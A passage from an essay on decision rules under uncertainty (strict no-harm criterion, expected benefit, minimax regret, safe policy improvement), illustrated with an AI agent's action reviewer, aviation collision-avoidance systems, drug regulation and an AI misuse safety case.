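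When the baseline outcome is the same at every point, as in Utah, maximin and the strict criterion give the same result. When it varies, the strict criterion favours the baseline even more than maximin does. With p between 0 and 5%, the worst expected loss per action is 5 without the reviewer and about 1.2 with it, both at p = 5%. Maximin therefore favours using the reviewer, but the reviewer fails the strict criterion because it does worse than the baseline at p = 0. Any measure that passes the strict criterion also passes maximin, because a measure that is no worse at any point cannot have a worse worst case.

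A defender of the strict criterion can reply that a measure that fails it now may pass later, because new evidence may rule out the case where the measure does harm, or a redesign may remove the loss there. Game theorists have described changes to a game, called safe Pareto improvements, that leave no player worse off however the original game would have gone. The reply works well for the reviewer, because a company can measure p and use the reviewer only where p is high enough. It works poorly for Utah, where only assumptions that Manski found hard to defend would have narrowed the range.

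The defender can also discard distributions that put nearly all their weight on remote cases, as Bewley's smaller sets do. But the defender then concedes that likelihood matters, and disagrees with people who average over beliefs only about how many distributions to keep.

### Consent

A weighted sum of benefits can be positive because large gains for some people outweigh small losses for others, who may never have agreed to the exchange. Users who only tidy spreadsheets would face delays and blocked actions from the reviewer, while nearly all the protection would go to users whose agents read hostile web pages. The strict criterion rules this out, at least in expectation, because the measure must help or do no harm in each kind of deployment.

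This argument applies much more to deployment conditions than to uncertain parameters. Deployments with different values of p have different users, so averaging over p offsets one group's losses with another group's gains. Averaging over t, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, combines possible outcomes for the same users. At p = 0.5%, B is −0.10 if t is 0.2 and +0.28 if t is 0.95. Those users might accept the gamble if asked, and an evaluator who averages over t on their behalf isn't using them for anyone else's benefit. Consent therefore supports a weaker rule that B, averaged over uncertain parameters, should be zero or more under every deployment condition.

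Democracies apply the underlying principle unevenly. Manski notes that medical researchers rely on volunteers for trials and work hard to obtain informed consent, whereas random tax audits, airport screening and jury service impose burdens on people selected by chance. Defenders of such policies can say everyone faced the same odds beforehand. That defence is weaker for the reviewer if the spreadsheet users already know their deployment is safe.

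A harder objection is that people harmed under the baseline have not consented either. At p = 5%, users lose 3.81 per action by going without the reviewer, and a strict rule would leave them with that loss to spare other users a loss of 0.2. Defenders answer that imposing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. In medicine, some writers give a death that a treatment causes more weight in their calculations than a death it could have prevented.

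*The Application Matters* (2026) tests this idea on a variant of Russian roulette. Switching away from the status quo has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would otherwise have died and a 5/42 chance of killing one who would have lived, so it lowers the player's risk of death by 1/42. But if a death caused counts twice as much as a life saved, the score for switching is (6 − 10)/42, and the rule recommends staying with the status quo, which is more dangerous. The article calls this counterintuitive but acknowledges that an argument from intuition has limited force. The case is awkward for the consent argument because the extra weight increases the risk to the player it is meant to protect.

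The strict criterion does not give this result, because it compares expected outcomes at each point. At a point like this one, B is +1/42, so the switch passes. The criterion is still open to the objection about people at other points. A company that deploys an AI agent is also hardly a bystander to the damage the agent does, so it can't easily describe leaving out the reviewer as merely failing to help.

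### Losses that cannot be undone

We can often withdraw a measure that turns out badly, but withdrawing it doesn't undo all the harm it has done. Banning a drug, for example, doesn't bring back the patients it killed. This is a reason to require more than a better average outcome before adopting a measure.

Wrongly refusing a measure can have lasting effects too. In Manski's account of American drug regulation, decisions to reject a superior drug are often permanent because patients stop using it and produce no further data, whereas monitoring after approval eventually corrects some decisions to approve an inferior one. Manski argues more generally, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, that deference to the status quo in collective decisions can prevent a society from learning what an innovation is worth.

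The patient needs to know whether the loss can be reversed, while Manski is concerned with whether the policy can be reversed. A small trial with volunteers can partly address his concern, since it produces evidence without exposing everyone to the loss. But a rule that allowed no harm even in the trial would also prevent us from getting that evidence.

Irreversible losses may also occur mostly in the baseline, without the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks a legitimate action, the user can usually run it later, but a user whose agent deletes the only copy of a database may never get it back. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to adopt this reviewer, but it supports a strict standard for measures whose own failures are permanent, such as an automatic shutdown that could cut power to medical equipment.

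### The burden of proof and the status quo

Many institutions place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. Manski describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a new drug by a statistical test whose starting hypothesis is that the drug is no better than the existing treatment. If the trial does not reject that hypothesis, the existing treatment stays in use. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, argues that some standard uses of statistics are "Knightian in spirit". A confidence interval can serve as his set of distributions. An evaluator who adopts a measure only when the whole interval for B lies above zero is requiring the measure to help at every value of B that the data leave open.

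There are sensible reasons to place the burden of proof on those who propose a change. People have experience of the existing arrangement, while a new one may have effects that nobody has yet seen, and its proponents are usually best placed to investigate them. Yet this practice can also keep useful things out. In Northwestern University's *Imprecise findings in COVID-19 drug trials could steer clinicians away* (2020), Manski says that requiring statistical significance creates a bias towards standard care and against innovative treatments. People may also favour this burden of proof partly out of habit. In *Status quo bias in decision making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that people stick with the status quo disproportionately often, both in experiments and in university staff's real choices of health and retirement plans.

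Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, offers a clean test of whether the status quo deserves this protection. An old drug saves 10% of patients and a new one saves 20%. A doctor gives each patient saved by switching a value of 1, and each patient killed by switching a value of −λ, where λ is greater than 1. If q is the share of patients who would survive on the old drug but die on the new one, the score for switching is

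10% + (1 − λ)q

If survival on one drug is independent of survival on the other, q is 10% × 80% = 8%, and the doctor keeps the worse drug whenever λ exceeds 2.25. If chemists had discovered the better drug first, the same doctor would prescribe it. Strzalecki doubts that anyone who wants to do no harm would let the choice depend on the order of discovery. He accepts that a new drug may have undiscovered side effects, but thinks analysts should model that uncertainty explicitly.

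The strict criterion would pass the new drug in this example, because B is +10 percentage points. Over a region, though, its verdict can depend on history in the same way. Adding a reviewer fails because of the loss at p = 0. Removing a reviewer who is already in place has a benefit of −B, which is −0.6 at p = 1%, so that fails too. If two companies had identical agents and users but only one started with a reviewer, that company would have to keep its reviewer and the other would have to go on without one. Bewley can accept this because he holds only that staying put is permissible, but a duty to stay put is harder to accept.

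Fixing the baseline as the absence of the measure, whatever is in place today, would remove the dependence on history. Strzalecki allows that the extra weight on deaths may be justified when the default is no treatment, but sees no case for it when the default is merely the older drug. With a fixed baseline, an existing reviewer would have to pass the same test as a proposed one. But a company would then have to dismiss a reviewer who prevents a great deal of damage if the region included a single deployment with nothing to prevent.

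### Weights chosen to suit

The remaining argument for strictness concerns the evaluators. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, observes that researchers have powerful incentives to make assumptions far stronger than they can defend, because colleagues and the public reward definite conclusions. Weights over a region are easy to adjust to reach a preferred conclusion. In the earlier example, where some deployments have nothing to prevent and the rest have a p of 1%, the reviewer gains 0.04 per action on average if 70% of deployments are in the safe group and loses 0.04 if 80% are, and nobody could show before deployment that either share was wrong.

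Under the strict criterion, the choice between 70% and 80% makes no difference. The criterion also does not require q, a quantity the evaluator needs when counting individuals harmed. In Strzalecki's example, even a perfect trial shows only the share of patients each drug saves, so q could be anything from 0 to 10%. If q is 0, the new drug ranks higher whatever the value of λ, but if q is 10%, it ranks lower whenever λ exceeds 2. B depends only on the difference between the two expected outcomes, which a trial can estimate.

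However, someone who can't adjust the weights can still adjust the region. The reviewer passes if the region starts at p = 0.3% and fails if it starts at 0.2%, so an advocate will be tempted to start the region at 0.3% and an opponent at 0.2%.

Outsiders are more likely to expose a wrong boundary than a wrong weight. They can refute "No deployment has a p below 0.3%" by finding a single deployment with a p of 0.2%, whereas testing "Seventy per cent of deployments have nothing to prevent" requires a representative sample. The advantage is limited, because telling 0.2% from 0.3% is slow. Estimating a p in that range with a standard error of 0.025 percentage points takes about 40,000 actions, and someone has to judge whether each was harmful.

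### Adopting a measure and calling it harmless

The strict criterion, used so far as a rule for *adopting* a measure, can also be a rule for *claiming* that a measure is harmless. Under the claim rule, a company may use the reviewer for any reason, but may say that the reviewer does no harm across a region only if B is zero or more throughout that region.

American drug law has had rules of both kinds. According to Manski, until 1938 the FDA could outlaw labels and advertising that made unsupported claims of safety or effectiveness, but it could not stop the sale of a supposed medicine. A 1938 act let the agency prohibit the sale of unsafe drugs, and amendments in 1962 required firms to show in trials that their drugs were safe and effective.

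The strongest objections to the adoption rule have little force against the claim rule. A company can withdraw a false claim of harmlessness without withdrawing the measure, so the claim rule doesn't block change or leave anyone unprotected. If B is negative in a remote corner of the region, the company can still adopt a measure that brings a large gain elsewhere, but it must narrow its claim. It could say, for example, that the reviewer does no harm where at least 0.25% of actions are harmful and the reviewer stops at least 80% of them, with costs and wrong blocks no higher than assumed. The claim rule also doesn't favor the status quo. Over a region that runs from p = 0 to 1%, it forbids both "adding the reviewer harms no deployment" and "removing the reviewer harms no deployment", because both are false.

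The arguments about probabilities and weights apply here unchanged, because no choice of weights can make "no harm anywhere" true if B is negative at some point. An evaluator who has shown only that the average of B is positive should claim only a positive average.

The claim rule also has problems. Since almost every measure does some harm somewhere, companies will rarely be able to claim harmlessness without a tolerance, and readers will have to check how large it is. Readers may also mistake the lack of a claim for evidence of harm. Manski and his co-author worried about a similar mistake in the COVID-19 trials, where imprecise results could lead people to think a treatment did not work.

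Accurate claims also protect only people who can act on them. A company that reads that the reviewer does harm when p is below 0.25% can decide not to use one. Its employees and customers may not have that choice, so for them the argument from consent is still relevant to whether the company should adopt the measure.

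## The case for weighing gains against losses

A company that cannot truthfully call its reviewer harmless still has to decide whether to use it. One way is to multiply B at each point of the region by the probability that a deployment falls there, and add up the results. The sum is the *expected benefit*, and on this view the company should adopt the reviewer whenever the sum is positive. A loss counts against the reviewer in proportion to its size and probability, but a loss at one point does not automatically rule the reviewer out.

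Suppose the reviewer stops 80% of harmful actions and the company has two kinds of deployment. In 90% of them the agent tidies spreadsheets, 0.1% of its actions are harmful and B is −0.12 per action. In the other 10% it reads hostile web pages, 2% of its actions are harmful and B is +1.40. The expected benefit per action is

0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 1.40 = +0.03

so the company adopts the reviewer, although nine deployments out of ten lose by it. With 1,000 deployments of 1,000 actions each, the 900 spreadsheet deployments lose about 108,000 units in total and the 100 web deployments gain about 140,000. The strict criterion would have the company give up the 140,000 to avoid losing the 108,000.

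But if spreadsheets make up 95% of deployments, the expected benefit is

0.95 × (−0.12) + 0.05 × 1.40 = −0.04

and the company rejects the same reviewer. B is unchanged in both kinds of deployment, and only the weights are different. The sign changes when web deployments fall below about 8% of the total.

### Why the average should decide

The simplest argument for choosing by the average is that it gives better results in the long run. Over many independent deployments, total gains and losses come close to those expected from the averages, so a company that always picks the option with the higher average will almost always end up with the higher total.

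The long-run argument depends on the deployments being independent. If every deployment uses the same automatic reviewer and t turns out to be low, it is low everywhere, and no lucky deployments make up for the unlucky ones. The argument therefore supports averaging over deployment conditions much better than it supports averaging over uncertain parameters. The objection from consent, by contrast, is strongest against averaging over deployment conditions.

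A second argument applies even to a decision a company makes only once. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions must rank the gambles by their expected utility, where utility is some measure of how good each outcome is. One condition is completeness, which Bewley drops, and another is continuity. Continuity requires that if A is better than the baseline and C is worse, a gamble between A and C is also better than the baseline when the chance of A is high enough. Most people accept this in daily life, for example when they drive across town to save money on a fridge despite a tiny risk of dying in a crash.

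The strict criterion violates continuity. If every deployment reads hostile web pages, B is +1.40 everywhere and the reviewer passes. If just one deployment in a million, or even one in a billion, switches to spreadsheets, the reviewer fails.

Defenders of the strict criterion can answer that von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, whereas an evaluator often has none. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theorem in 1954 to people who have only their own degrees of belief. But his conditions again include completeness, so an evaluator who finds some options incomparable has no reason to accept the conclusion. The argument for weighing gains against losses is strongest when a company has data on its deployments and uses the strict criterion anyway.

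The theorem also concerns utility, and a B measured in money or hours may not measure utility. A company that one bad incident could bankrupt should set L, the loss from a harmful action that goes through, well above the cost of repairing the damage. The choice of L can matter as much as the weights. With 95% spreadsheets, raising L from 100 to 200 raises the expected benefit from −0.04 to +0.11.

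### Size and probability

The most common complaint about the strict criterion is that it ignores the size and likelihood of a loss. A measure that gains 4 units per action everywhere except in one deployment in a million, where it loses 0.2, fails the criterion. A measure that loses 4 units everywhere also fails, and the criterion gives an evaluator no way to prefer the first.

Someone who favours strictness can still look at the size of the harm region and the worst loss in it, and will prefer the first measure. But using those figures to choose between failing measures is already a form of weighing. The disagreement is then about how to weigh, and in particular whether losses should count for more than equal gains.

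Weighing requires the evaluator to say how likely each point is, but for the reviewer the evaluator needs only the average of p, because B increases linearly with p. With 90% spreadsheets the average p is 0.29%, just above the break-even value of 0.25%, and with 95% it is 0.195%, just below. Two companies with very different mixes of deployments should make the same decision if their average p is the same.

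Even one average can be hard to estimate. Most deployments in the example have a p of 0.1% and a few have a p of 2%, so a sample's average depends heavily on how many of the dangerous deployments it includes. For a standard error half as large as the gap between 0.29% and 0.25%, the company would need to measure p in about 800 randomly chosen deployments.

The shortcut also fails if t varies with p. For example, reviewers in the web deployments might see so many alarming requests that they tire and catch only half of the harmful actions. B in those deployments would then drop from +1.40 to +0.80, and the expected benefit with 90% spreadsheets from +0.03 to −0.03. An evaluator who estimated p and t separately and multiplied the averages would miss this.

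When the data don't determine the weights, the evaluator can publish the break-even share of 8%, as in Robust Decision Making, or apply Bewley's rule to several plausible distributions.

### Collisions prevented and collisions caused

Aviation engineers have weighed the gains and losses of safety systems for decades. An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) gives the pilot instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, lists TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa/Xo as the only such systems currently mandated for operations in Europe. The instructions are usually right, but they could in principle send an aircraft into the path of another when it would otherwise have passed safely.

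Engineers summarise the net effect in a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it

A risk ratio of 0 means the system removes all risk, 1 means it makes no difference, and anything above 1 means it makes collisions more likely. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter*, whose text dates from the early 2000s, puts the reduction in risk at a factor of 25, or a risk ratio of 0.04, when both aircraft have ACAS and both pilots follow its instructions. The ratio for actual traffic also includes encounters in which a pilot ignores the instruction or the other aircraft has no ACAS.

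The same ratio can apply to collisions with the ground. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose a way for the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify an automatic system that steers small aircraft away from terrain. The agency sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. They divide the collisions that remain with the system into three groups:

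risk ratio = (non-preventable + unresolved + induced) / risk without the system

A *non-preventable* collision is one that the system was not designed to prevent, for example because it switches off when the landing gear is down. In an *unresolved* collision, the system intervenes but the aircraft still hits the ground. An *induced* collision is one that the system causes by intervening when there was no danger.

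The split reveals something that the ratio hides. The figures here are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions without the system | 100 | 100 |
| Collisions it does not prevent | 4 | 1 |
| Collisions it induces | 0 | 3 |
| Risk ratio | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An evaluator who cares only about expected collisions would be indifferent between A and B. Many people would prefer A, because B kills people who would otherwise have landed safely.

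If R is the risk without the system and D the cost of a collision, then counting collisions alone,

B = R × D × (1 − risk ratio)

and B is positive exactly when the ratio is below 1. But the ratio counts safety alone. An equivalent ratio for the reviewer would be 0.2 at every p above zero, even in the spreadsheet deployments, where B is negative. The risk ratio is also an average over all the situations in which aircraft fly. A system with a ratio of 0.04 overall could have a ratio above 1 in some rare type of approach, and only separate figures for that approach would show it.

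### "Do no harm" in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft when a crash into the ground is imminent, flies it clear and hands it back to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

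Its designers worked to three requirements, in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues admit that putting collision prevention last may seem odd for a collision avoidance system, but report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

The first requirement covers harm that the recovery itself could do. The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. It must not start during aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem that Auto GCAS relies on has failed. Under the second requirement, the recovery must not start during a landing, and the pilot must be able to turn the system off.

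One practical reason to put avoiding interference ahead of protection is that users may turn off a system that interferes, and then it can't protect them. One pilot told researchers that a single false *fly-up*, an automatic climb with no collision to avoid, would probably make pilots switch the system off. Users of AI agents who tire of approval prompts may likewise turn them off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that begins with less time than that to spare does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

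FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions of the system for other aircraft, says the first requirement is not to make safety worse. The system switches itself off if it cannot verify its sensor readings of the aircraft's orientation, because acting on wrong readings might pull the aircraft into the ground. More generally, it does nothing when it is unclear that acting would help. According to the project, the F-16 fleet has many documented saves and had no crashes of the kind the system is meant to prevent in the more than eight years after installation. This is good evidence that the system prevents crashes, but such crashes are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to measure a small risk added by the system itself.

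No working system could promise to "do no harm" in the literal sense of never making any flight more dangerous. LeClair and colleagues state that every safety system that assists with an aircraft's functions has a non-zero probability of causing harm, and the only Auto GCAS certain never to steer a safe aircraft into danger is one that never takes the controls. Hobbs and colleagues group the first two requirements under *innocuity*, which they define as having no *unacceptable* impact on the rest of the design. In practice, then, "do no harm" limits how often the system may cause harm and requires designers to leave control with the pilot in doubtful cases, which is weaker than the strict no-harm criterion.

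### How much induced risk to accept

LeClair and colleagues propose numerical limits for small single-engine aircraft.

| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary recovery in cruise, with the system working as designed | 1 in 1,000 |
| Recovery that fails to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Erroneous recovery that creates a risk of collision, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
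| Erroneous recovery that creates a risk of collision, en route | 1 in 100,000 |

They took the last two limits from existing guidance on how often an ACAS may give a false instruction because of a fault. These limits are lenient by aviation standards. Regulators normally require more severe failures to be rarer, and a "hazardous" failure must occur less than once per 100,000 flight hours in the lightest class of small aircraft and less than once per 10 million in the class closest to airliners. LeClair and colleagues interpret the looser limits for ACAS as an acknowledgement that a safety system can be worth having despite the collisions it may cause.

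In the table, the limit on creating a danger is also ten to a hundred times tighter than the limit on failing to avert one. They consider a system that fails to save an aircraft already in danger potentially acceptable, since even an occasional life saved is a gain, but they regard a system that puts a safe aircraft in danger as altogether different, "philosophically and from a regulatory perspective". This departs from a pure weighing of expected deaths, which counts a death caused the same as a death not prevented. A system must do more good than harm overall and also keep the harm it causes below a separate limit.

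Meeting the limit on induced risk would not by itself prove that a system saves lives. According to LeClair and colleagues, American general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, from all causes. If a system made dangerous errors at exactly the en-route limit and every error ended in a fatal crash, it would cause about as many fatal accidents as there are now. At the limit for flight near airports, it would cause about ten times as many. The comparison is rough because the accident rate averages all phases of flight, but it shows that the proposal relies on pilots correcting nearly all of these errors. LeClair and colleagues think pilots will probably correct them in daylight and clear weather, but are less certain about cloud, where the pilot must first check other instruments to find out whether the system is wrong. They also suggest suppressing most activations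 near airports, where pilots have the least time to react.

Whether a system saves lives depends on what would have happened without it from the moment it acts. Safety engineers conventionally assume that the aircraft is flying normally and ask how often a fault could make the situation dangerous. But when Auto GCAS activates correctly, the aircraft is already seconds from the ground, so even an imperfect recovery may be much better than none. The pilot might still have pulled up unaided, so LeClair and colleagues say that avoiding the ground some of the time is not enough if a person would have succeeded more often.

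They would also confine this reasoning to systems that act when disaster is already likely, and they warn that it does not generally apply to the failure rates of automated or autonomous systems. It would not apply to the AI reviewer, which intervenes in every action even though nearly all of them are harmless. A comparison with aviation better suits a measure that stays inactive until something has gone badly wrong.

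Test flights alone also cannot show that a system meets such limits. The research behind the proposal included 61.3 hours of flying, and an error that occurs once in 10,000 hours would almost certainly not appear in that time. LeClair and colleagues therefore call for large numbers of simulated flights with randomly varied conditions.

### Expected harm from misuse of an AI assistant

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to an AI assistant in an example safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer argues that, with safeguards such as refusal training and classifiers that block dangerous answers, the expected harm from people misusing the assistant stays below a set threshold, even though some misuse may still succeed.

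In slightly simplified notation, Clymer and colleagues compute the expected damage per year as

R = N × D × ∫ s(τ) g(τ) dτ

N is the expected number of serious attempts at misuse in a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance that an attempt succeeds after τ hours of work is s(τ), and g(τ) is the distribution of the time people are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success. In the model, safeguards lower that average by slowing attempts down, so people make less progress in the same time.

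Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 10 attempts a year, 80% of them short and 20% long, and that each successful attempt does 1,000 units of damage.

| | Success, short attempts | Success, long attempts | Average success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28% | 28 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.46% | 46 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.5% | 4% | 1.2% | 120 |

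The assistant with safeguards causes 18 more units of expected damage than having no assistant, but 74 fewer than the same assistant without safeguards. Both figures combine common attempts that rarely succeed with rarer attempts that succeed more often, just as the reviewer's expected benefit combines spreadsheet and web deployments.

The inputs are much less certain than accident rates in aviation. Experts on the threat have to estimate N, D and the time people will invest, with few if any past cases to learn from. Since R is a product, the errors multiply. If N, D and the average chance of success could each be three times too high or too low, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to about 1,240 units, rather than 46. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but advise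 caution where the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details. They also recommend that developers keep updating the estimate after release, and improve the safeguards or restrict access before the risk exceeds the threshold. An expected value can therefore guide a decision even if the first estimate is poor, provided the harm builds up slowly enough for the developer to respond.

Another way to handle the uncertainty is to use pessimistic values. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative so that the model tends to overstate the risk. They warn that evaluations can become so conservative that they amount to "crying wolf" and burden AI companies unnecessarily. In the example, setting all three quantities at the top of their ranges multiplies the estimate by 27. A developer with a threshold of 100 units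 would then withhold an assistant whose best estimate was 46. The strict criterion has the same weakness because it also depends on the worst combination of values.

Clymer and colleagues also mention an argument that they leave out of their safety case. A developer might claim that its models are safe on balance, even if some people misuse them, because they make society more resilient, for example by helping to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This argument weighs expected benefits against harms across society, and it needs estimates of the benefits that are at least as good as the estimates of the harms.

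A value that is conservative for one decision can be generous for another. If the developer doubles N to be careful, the expected damage with safeguards rises from 46 to 92, which counts against releasing the assistant. But the damage the safeguards prevent also doubles, from 74 to 148, which makes the safeguards look better. Someone deciding whether to release the assistant should therefore err towards a high N, while someone deciding whether the safeguards justify the burden they place on legitimate users should check that they still do when N is low.

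## The case for limiting the loss or falling back on the baseline

Someone who finds the strict criterion too severe and a weighted sum too permissive can cap the loss, allowing B to be negative at some points but never by more than an agreed amount. They can also use the measure only where they have good evidence that it helps, and keep the baseline everywhere else.

### Improving on a strategy that already works

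Machine learning researchers have worked out the idea of falling back on the baseline in some detail. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a company that has data from running its current *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state a system can be in. The company wants to find a better policy without risking a worse one. It uses its data to build a simulator, which will be wrong in places. For each action in each state, Petrik and colleagues therefore bound how far the simulator's probabilities for the next state can be from the true ones. All the models within these bounds form the *uncertainty set*, which contains the true model if the bounds are right.

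Let ρ(π, ξ) be the expected total reward of policy π in model ξ, and let π_B be the current policy, which serves as the baseline. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy that solves

max over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)]

The expression in brackets is the benefit B of switching to π if ξ is the true model. The inner minimum finds the model in which π compares worst with the baseline, and the outer maximum picks the policy whose worst comparison is best. The baseline is one of the available policies, and its benefit over itself is zero in every model, so the highest achievable minimum can't be negative. The chosen policy therefore does at least as well as the baseline in every model in the set. If the data are too poor to support any improvement, the company can keep the baseline.

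This guarantee is only as good as the bounds, which depend on how often each action appears in the data. By Petrik and colleagues' formula, a system with 36 states and four actions needs about 6,600 observations of every action in every state to lower the bound to 0.1 with 95% confidence, where the largest possible error is 2. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the data requirements of such guarantees as substantial.

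The guarantee also applies to an average over the system's possible starting states. A policy can satisfy it and still do worse than the baseline from one starting state, provided it does better from others. If the starting states represent different groups of customers, one group may do worse than under the baseline in every model, which the argument from consent rules out.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

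The usual way to check that a new policy is safe is to compare its lowest return in any model with the baseline's highest return in any model. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject a better policy. In their example, an uncertain event affects both policies equally. If it turns out well, the new policy returns 11 and the baseline 10. If it turns out badly, they return −9 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10, and would reject even the baseline if it were compared with itself.

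Subtracting within each model, as in the formula above, gives +1 in both cases, so the company adopts the new policy. Matched runs work for a similar reason, except that the two versions share chance events rather than unknown facts about the world.

### Accepting a policy whole or mixing it with the baseline

Many methods either adopt the new policy everywhere or reject it everywhere. One of them, *SNPL* (2025), checks candidate policies against several guardrails and returns the baseline if no candidate passes. This is safe, but it can discard improvements that the data clearly support.

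*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) describes a system made of two separate parts, with an equal chance of starting in either. A company has a good model of one part and a poor model of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new policy gains 10 over the baseline in the well-understood part and anything from −20 to +30 in the other. Its worst average gain is (10 − 20)/2 = −5, so a company that must accept or reject it whole keeps the baseline and gains nothing. If the company instead uses the new policy in the first part and the baseline in the second, its average gain is certain to be (10 + 0)/2 = 5.

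In most systems the parts are connected, because an action in one state affects which states come next. A change that looks good in one state can lead to others that the company understands poorly. Petrik and colleagues' formula accounts for this by scoring the whole mixture.

The best mixture may also involve chance. Another of their examples has two possible models, and the company can take either of two new actions or toss a coin to choose between them.

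| | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Smallest gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First action | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each action improves on the baseline in only one of the models, and the company doesn't know which model is true. Tossing a coin to choose between the actions gives an expected gain of 0.5 in both models. Randomising whether to use the reviewer would still leave a loss at p = 0, because reviewing only some of the actions makes the loss smaller but doesn't remove it. Randomising helps when a company has several measures that do good in different circumstances and no harm in the rest.

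The formula is hard to solve. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard, because a model that is bad for the new policy may be just as bad for the baseline, and the search has to consider both at once. If the company knows exactly how the system behaves under the baseline, the baseline's return is a single number, and standard methods can solve the rest.

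Their practical algorithm assumes the company does know this. The assumption is often reasonable, since the data usually come from running the baseline, but if it is wrong, the proof of safety no longer applies.

They tested the algorithm in two simulations. The first modelled customers using a website, with 12 stages of interaction and three levels of customer state, such as satisfaction. The baseline was the best policy that ignored the customer's state. Averaged over 40 runs, the algorithm reliably improved on the baseline, and with little data it did significantly better than the methods that accept or reject a policy whole. Optimising the simulator as if it were accurate could produce a policy significantly worse than the baseline. The second simulation involved buying and selling electricity with a battery. The physics of the battery was known, so the only uncertainty was about movements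 between ten price levels, which the baseline lumped into three. The algorithm did best in most cases, though this was an average of only five runs. In both simulations the baseline ignored useful information by design, which left plenty of room for improvement.

### Two meanings of regret

Petrik and colleagues call the quantity they minimise "robust baseline regret". Decision theorists use the word *regret* differently, and the two uses can lead to opposite decisions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses the classic definition from a 1951 article by Leonard Savage, in which an option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option available in the true state of the world. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

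Suppose a company knows that p is either 0.1% or 2%, but not which, and that its reviewer stops 80% of harmful actions.

| | B if p = 0.1% | B if p = 2% | Smallest gain over the baseline | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | −0.12 | +1.40 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |

Under Petrik and colleagues' rule, the company goes without the reviewer, because its smallest gain is then 0 rather than −0.12. Under Savage's rule, it uses the reviewer, because its largest regret is then 0.12 rather than 1.40. The first rule gives the baseline a special place and doesn't count what the company loses by sticking with it. Savage's rule counts that loss because it treats the baseline as one option among others, so Manski's complaint that maximin leaves out the error of keeping a worse treatment doesn't apply to it.

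Minimax regret still limits harm to some extent. If the baseline is among the options, the best option is at least as good as the baseline, so a measure's loss against the baseline cannot exceed its regret. Here the company will lose at most 0.12 per action relative to the baseline.

With only two options, the rule is to adopt a measure if its largest gain anywhere in the region exceeds its largest loss. The rule needs no probabilities, but they also can't change its answer. The company would use the reviewer even if it were 99% sure that p is 0.1%, although the expected benefit would then be negative. The answer also depends heavily on the region's edges. If p starts at zero, the largest loss is 0.2, and the largest gain exceeds that once the region extends past p = 0.5%. As with the strict criterion, an advocate can therefore change the result by choosing the region.

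Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose someone proposes a third measure that gains 2 per action if p is 0.1% but loses 10 if p is 2%. Its largest regret is 11.40, so it comes last. But the best achievable result at p = 0.1% is now 2, which raises the reviewer's largest regret to 2.12 and the baseline's to 2.00. The company would now reject the reviewer, although neither the reviewer nor the baseline has changed.

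### Minimax regret in climate policy

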